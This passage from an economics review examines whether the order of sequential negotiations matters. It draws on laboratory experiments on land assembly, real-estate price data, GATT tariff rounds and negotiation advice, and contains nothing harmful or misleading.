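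Keeping the details private doesn't protect the central party either. In another version, both disputes are under way at once and all three parties are equally credible. When one dispute ends, the remaining partner sees that it has ended but not who gave in. Since the central party may have given in, the partner becomes less convinced that it is stubborn. Both partners gain from this uncertainty, and the central party gains nothing. A central party that has just won would want the remaining partner to know how the dispute ended, whereas Noe and Wang's buyer wants the next seller to know nothing about the earlier negotiation.

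The advice to start with the less stubborn partner depends on two strong assumptions: that the parties can't offer a compromise, and that a central party that gives in once is known to be flexible in every negotiation. If a government yields to one small creditor because the sum is trivial, a larger creditor may learn very little about how it will behave when billions are at stake.

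## Evidence from experiments and real negotiations

When a project needs two plots, theory predicts that the owner who sells second has the advantage if the buyer pays each owner on signing, and that the owner who sells first has it if the buyer owes nothing until both have agreed. Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011) tested these predictions in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, with people playing a buyer and two sellers for real money.

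### Two sellers in the laboratory

Swope and colleagues compared talks held one after the other with talks held at the same time, and contingent contracts with non-contingent ones. Everyone knew what the plots were worth, and waiting cost nothing.

The results matched neither prediction. The second seller was predicted to earn more with non-contingent contracts, but when one seller did earn more, it was the first. With contingent contracts, the first seller did not have the predicted advantage. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues also report in the 2010 version of the paper that most sellers in every sequential treatment said they would rather bargain first.

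Failed talks may explain part of this. In the two-plot project worth 100, with equal bargaining power, the first seller should get 25 and the second 50. But if the second talks fail, the second seller sells nothing, while the first keeps what the buyer has paid. If the second talks failed more than half the time, and the buyer had not allowed for this when agreeing the first price, the first seller would earn more on average than the second. Swope and colleagues found that non-contingent contracts made failure more likely.

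Sellers bargained more aggressively and took longer to agree when the talks took place in sequence. Cai's model predicts delay in sequential talks because each seller refuses to settle, hoping to be the last one left. That hope can't have been the main motive in this experiment if most sellers wanted to go first. Sellers also lost nothing by waiting, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would hold out if waiting left them worse off.

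Sequential purchases can also fail outright. In *Buying up the Block*, Goswami, Noe and Wang (2017) had a developer buy land from many owners, all of whom had to sell before the project could create any value. In theory, paying cash to one owner after another leads to a single, efficient outcome, but in the laboratory failed talks destroyed 60 per cent of the surplus on average. A more complex arrangement, in which the developer made a conditional offer, halved the loss. This supports the view that a buyer of complementary plots should avoid payments it can't recover. However, the experiment compared contracts and did not test whether the developer should approach some owners before others.

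### When the buyer chooses whom to approach

In *Fairness and Transparency in One-to-Many Bargaining with Complementarity*, Mak and Zwick (2024) let the buyer choose the order of negotiations. Two objects were worth 100 to the buyer together and nothing separately. The buyer could make an offer to either seller. A seller who refused could make a counteroffer in the next round, and if the buyer refused that, the buyer could again choose which seller to approach. After every round, there was a 10 per cent chance that the game would end, and a buyer who had bought only one object by then lost the money paid for it.

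Each seller's object earned income until it was sold, $1 a round for one seller and $5 for the other. Since a game could be expected to last another ten rounds, the objects were worth $10 and $50 to their owners.

In theory, the buyer should start with the low-value seller, pay 16.48, and buy the second object for 73.68 in the next round. The opposite order doesn't work because the buyer would have to pay the low-value seller 52.63 in the second deal, leaving 47.37. Allowing for the chance that the game ends before that deal, the buyer would expect to keep 0.9 × 47.37, or about 42.6, which is too little to pay the first seller, whose object is worth 50.

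The buyers didn't see this. They made only about half of their opening offers to the low-value seller, and they did not noticeably improve with practice. Each range in the table covers the averages from the first six games and the last six, in two versions of the experiment.

| | Theory | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the buyer got both objects | 90% | 40–44% |
| *In those games:* | | |
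| Low-value seller sold first | 100% | 42–61% |
| Rounds needed for both deals | 2 | 7–9 |
| Price paid to the low-value seller | 16.48 | 24–30 |
| Price paid to the high-value seller | 73.68 | 41–43 |

Slow bargaining explains much of the failure to get both objects, because a game that needs eight rounds has only a 48 per cent chance of lasting that long. Buyers who got both objects earned 27 to 35 on average, about three times what theory predicted. But across all games, buyers earned no more than predicted, because so many had paid for an object they couldn't use.

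The most direct test of hold-out is how much sellers demand. If hold-out occurs, the last remaining seller should ask for much more than one who still has a rival for the buyer's attention.

| Seller | Sellers left | Predicted demand | Average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value | Both | 17 | 36–39 |
| Low-value | Only this one | 57 | 32–36 |
| High-value | Both | 36 | 54–57 |
| High-value | Only this one | 76 | 50–61 |

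The low-value sellers asked for slightly less when they sold last, and the high-value sellers asked for about the same. Final prices did not differ significantly between first and second deals either. Mak and Zwick estimate that sellers regarded about 46 per cent of a deal's value as their fair share whether or not the other seller had already sold, so in effect they bargained as if there were no other seller.

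If a seller always wants about half, the buyer has little reason to care about the order, which could also help explain why selling second brought no advantage in the earlier experiment. But professional negotiators probably would not behave this way. The high-value sellers who completed a deal accepted about 42 for an object with an expected value of 50 if they kept it. Some may have preferred a certain payment to an uncertain income. Others had probably not worked out what the object was worth, so they were unlikely to have worked out the value of bargaining last.

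Buyers tended to stay with one seller until the two agreed, although they could switch. Models in which the buyer moves back and forth between sellers to play them off against each other therefore describe these buyers poorly.

In one version of the experiment, sellers saw all the offers in the other negotiation, while in a second version they saw only that it was taking place and whether it had led to a deal. The results did not differ significantly, which is some evidence against the idea that hiding the terms of a deal changes how the parties divide the gains. This comparison does not test Noe and Wang's strategy, in which the buyer hides whether a deal exists, because the sellers here always knew.

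Other experiments give more support to the theory of hold-out. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts (2021), in *Hold out in land assembly for residential development*, cite a review by Winn and McCarter which found that landowners can increase their share by holding out, at the risk that the talks fail. They also cite work by Isaac and colleagues in which more competition between owners led to more successful negotiations. However, holding out is not quite the same as coming last, since an owner can refuse the first three offers and still be the first to sign.

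### The last plot in a real development

Property records show when each owner sold, so researchers can check whether the last one gets more. In *Land assembly*, Fu, McMillen and Somerville (2002) studied more than 700 sales of Hong Kong sites that were later redeveloped. The last lot in an assembled group sold at a premium. Lots that a developer would later combine with others sold at a discount, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the expected cost of the last lot. Theory predicts this pattern when the buyer pays on signing, but Swope and colleagues saw the opposite in the laboratory.

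Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts found a similar premium in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium. Their sample of 35,147 plots combined sales and land records with building permits issued between 2007 and mid-2017 for apartment buildings and other multifamily housing. Developers combining several plots paid about 17 per cent more for plots with a building than others paid for similar plots in single-plot projects. The last such plot they bought cost about another 9 per cent more. Developers paid no premium for empty land, even when it was in the same project as a plot with a building.

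The 9 per cent may not be the value of selling last, because nobody assigned the owners to their places at random. An owner who is stubborn or fond of the house takes longer to persuade and so tends to end up last. That owner might have got the same high price by agreeing first. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts found that differences in the prices owners would accept could not explain the 17 per cent premium for assembled plots over other plots. But stubbornness is likely to matter more for the 9 per cent difference between the last plot and earlier ones.

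Miceli and Segerson warn that a project becomes much harder to complete as the number of owners grows. In the Flemish data, plots in multi-plot projects were less likely to be redeveloped than similar plots in single-plot projects. Among multi-plot projects, however, Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts found no evidence that additional plots lowered the chances further. The average premium rose with the number of plots, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against the warning than it seems, because the sample contains only projects that had a permit, and developers who expected trouble with many owners may never have applied for one.

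### Which plot developers buy first

Krasteva and Yildirim cite the study from Hong Kong and two from American cities as evidence that an informed buyer starts with the more valuable plot.

The American studies are about prices. Cunningham (2013) found that land in Seattle sold for 18 per cent more when the buyer was assembling a larger site, and that the premium was higher for plots that made up a smaller part of the site. Plots near the center of a development may have cost more than those at the edge. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, estimated a premium of 15 to 40 per cent in Los Angeles. These premiums suggest that owners have bargaining power when a developer needs several plots, but they don't show which plot the developer bought first.

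The Hong Kong study offers more direct evidence on order. Krasteva and Yildirim quote a passage in which Fu and colleagues report patterns in the order of purchase. Developers seemed to weigh the risk of missing the sites they most wanted against greater exposure to hold-out, which suggests they chose the order with some care. This doesn't show that they started with the plot worth most on its own, or that doing so helped them.

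Cunningham's result about central plots fits more naturally with the models in which the buyer does not need every seller. A developer can often redesign a building to avoid a plot at the edge, but seldom one in the middle. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) describes how Edith Macefield turned down $750,000 for her house in Seattle in 2005. She was the last owner in the developers' way, but they changed their plans and built a shopping mall around three sides of the house.

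The same article describes how the Walt Disney Company bought thousands of acres in Florida through shell companies in the 1960s. The land's hundreds of owners didn't know that a single buyer was behind the purchases. Prices nearby soared after the *Orlando Sentinel* broke the story in October 1965. Noe and Wang's buyer hides only the order of its purchases, but Disney was also hiding the theme park, so we can't say how much of Disney's saving came from hiding the order.

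### Unequal bargainers and senior workers

Münster and Reisinger's advice on whom to approach first applies only if the partners differ in bargaining power. Good evidence shows that otherwise similar parties do differ in this way. Grennan's research found unequal bargaining ability among hospitals, which are the partners of a central device supplier. Münster and Reisinger also cite a 2026 study by De los Santos and colleagues, who found large differences in power between publishers that negotiate with Amazon and Barnes & Noble over e-books. According to Karsten and colleagues (2022), more skilled and experienced lawyers obtain better prices for their clients in company takeovers.

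Münster and Reisinger cite these studies only for the differences in bargaining power and don't discuss the order of the talks in them. If order affects prices, it could distort estimates of bargaining power. Economists usually infer bargaining ability from price differences that costs and demand don't explain. Suppose a supplier gives a better price to whichever hospital it meets first. A researcher who doesn't know the order would conclude that this hospital bargains well. Münster and Reisinger note that understanding how central parties choose the order may be important for such empirical work.

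Researchers have to guess the order in which a firm negotiates wages. Brügemann and colleagues relate the queue model to research on the return to seniority, but a payroll normally records when each worker joined the firm, not the order in which the firm negotiated wages this year, and the two orders may differ. Senior workers have also had longer to learn the job, and firms often lay them off last, so their pay could rise with seniority even if all wage talks took place at the same time.

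Unlike explanations based on skill or job security, the queue model predicts that each worker's gain over outside pay will be twice that of the next worker in the queue. In a firm with five identical workers, the first would gain 16 times as much as the last. Finding that pattern in payrolls would be much stronger evidence for the model than finding only that pay rises with seniority.

By contrast, a 1993 study by Willihnganz and Meyers, cited by Krasteva and Yildirim, found that interview order had no effect on whom a large utility company employed. Kelsky, the career consultant, likewise never saw the order of campus visits help or harm a candidate in her years on hiring committees. But an employer normally interviews all the candidates before making an offer, so the first candidate interviewed is not necessarily the first to bargain.

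### Tariff rounds under an equal-treatment rule

Governments have negotiated tariffs in sequence on a large scale. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), they met in a series of rounds, and in the first five they bargained in pairs, one product at a time. Under the agreement's most-favored-nation rule, a tariff cut that one member offered another also applied to all other members.

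In *Gradualism in the GATT*, Chan (2019) explains how this rule could make early deals too small. Suppose country A negotiates first with B and then with C. If A lowers its tariff in the talks with B, C's exporters also benefit, even if C later refuses to offer any concessions. The cut raises C's payoff if its talks with A fail, and leaves A with less to offer. In Chan's model, A therefore keeps its tariff high until the last negotiation. It asks B to cut tariffs at once and offers other concessions in return.

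Münster and Reisinger leave this effect out of their main model because they assume that a partner who refuses a deal is unaffected by the other partner's deal. Here the central party holds something back from the first partner to protect its position against the last. John Evans, a former member of the American delegation, described the same motive. He observed that if more rounds are to follow, a country's tariff has value as a bargaining chip, whatever the economic case for it.

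The figures are at least consistent with the argument. The four rounds held between 1949 and 1961 reduced tariffs by only 14 per cent in total, or less than 4 per cent a round. Governments then switched to formulas that cut tariffs across the board. The Kennedy Round of 1963–1967 reduced them by 38 per cent and the Tokyo Round of 1973–1979 by 33 per cent. The Kennedy Round also covered 33,000 tariff lines, compared with 4,400 concessions in the round before it.

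Still, the first round, in 1947, used the same product-by-product method, and Chan excludes it from the rounds that achieved little. Perhaps in 1947 governments gave up the tariffs they cared least about, which would have made the next rounds harder under any method. The comparison is also between two ways of bargaining, so it doesn't show what would have happened if A had met C before B.

In extensions of the model, A makes some cuts early if the first agreement takes effect well before the second, if the other concessions it can offer are limited, or if the later talks may well break down. Each of these conditions seems plausible for the GATT, and together they could explain why tariffs fell slowly instead of staying the same until a final round.

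### Vaccines, and whether to start with the easy parties

The European Commission's vaccine purchases are a real sequence with known dates, but they are no better as a test. The contracts with AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Moderna were for fewer doses each time, but this doesn't show that manufacturers sold less the later they came. The dates are when the talks ended, and several may have been going on at once. The pattern also leaves out the contracts with BioNTech-Pfizer and CureVac. And the companies differed in how much they could produce and how far their trials had progressed, so Münster and Reisinger's advice to start with the toughest of several similar partners may not have applied.

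Negotiation consultants have long told their clients to think about order. In 1996, James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, described cases, from land purchases to political endorsements, in which the negotiator had to decide whether to approach "harder" or "easier" players first. He and David Lax advise negotiators to get "the easy parties on board first" when the parties benefit from one another's agreements. Münster and Reisinger's model supports this advice when those benefits are moderate, but not when the parties are rivals.

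Cases like these show what negotiators worry about, but they are a poor guide to what works. Nobody can rerun a campaign for endorsements in the opposite order, and negotiators are more likely to talk about their successes than their failures.

An "easy" partner may be one with little bargaining power, an owner who doesn't much mind selling, or someone who already likes the proposal. With non-contingent payment, a buyer who needs every plot gains by starting with an owner who doesn't much mind selling, but not with one who is just a weak bargainer. In Chen and Zápal's committee, the best member to approach first may be the one with the most to lose.
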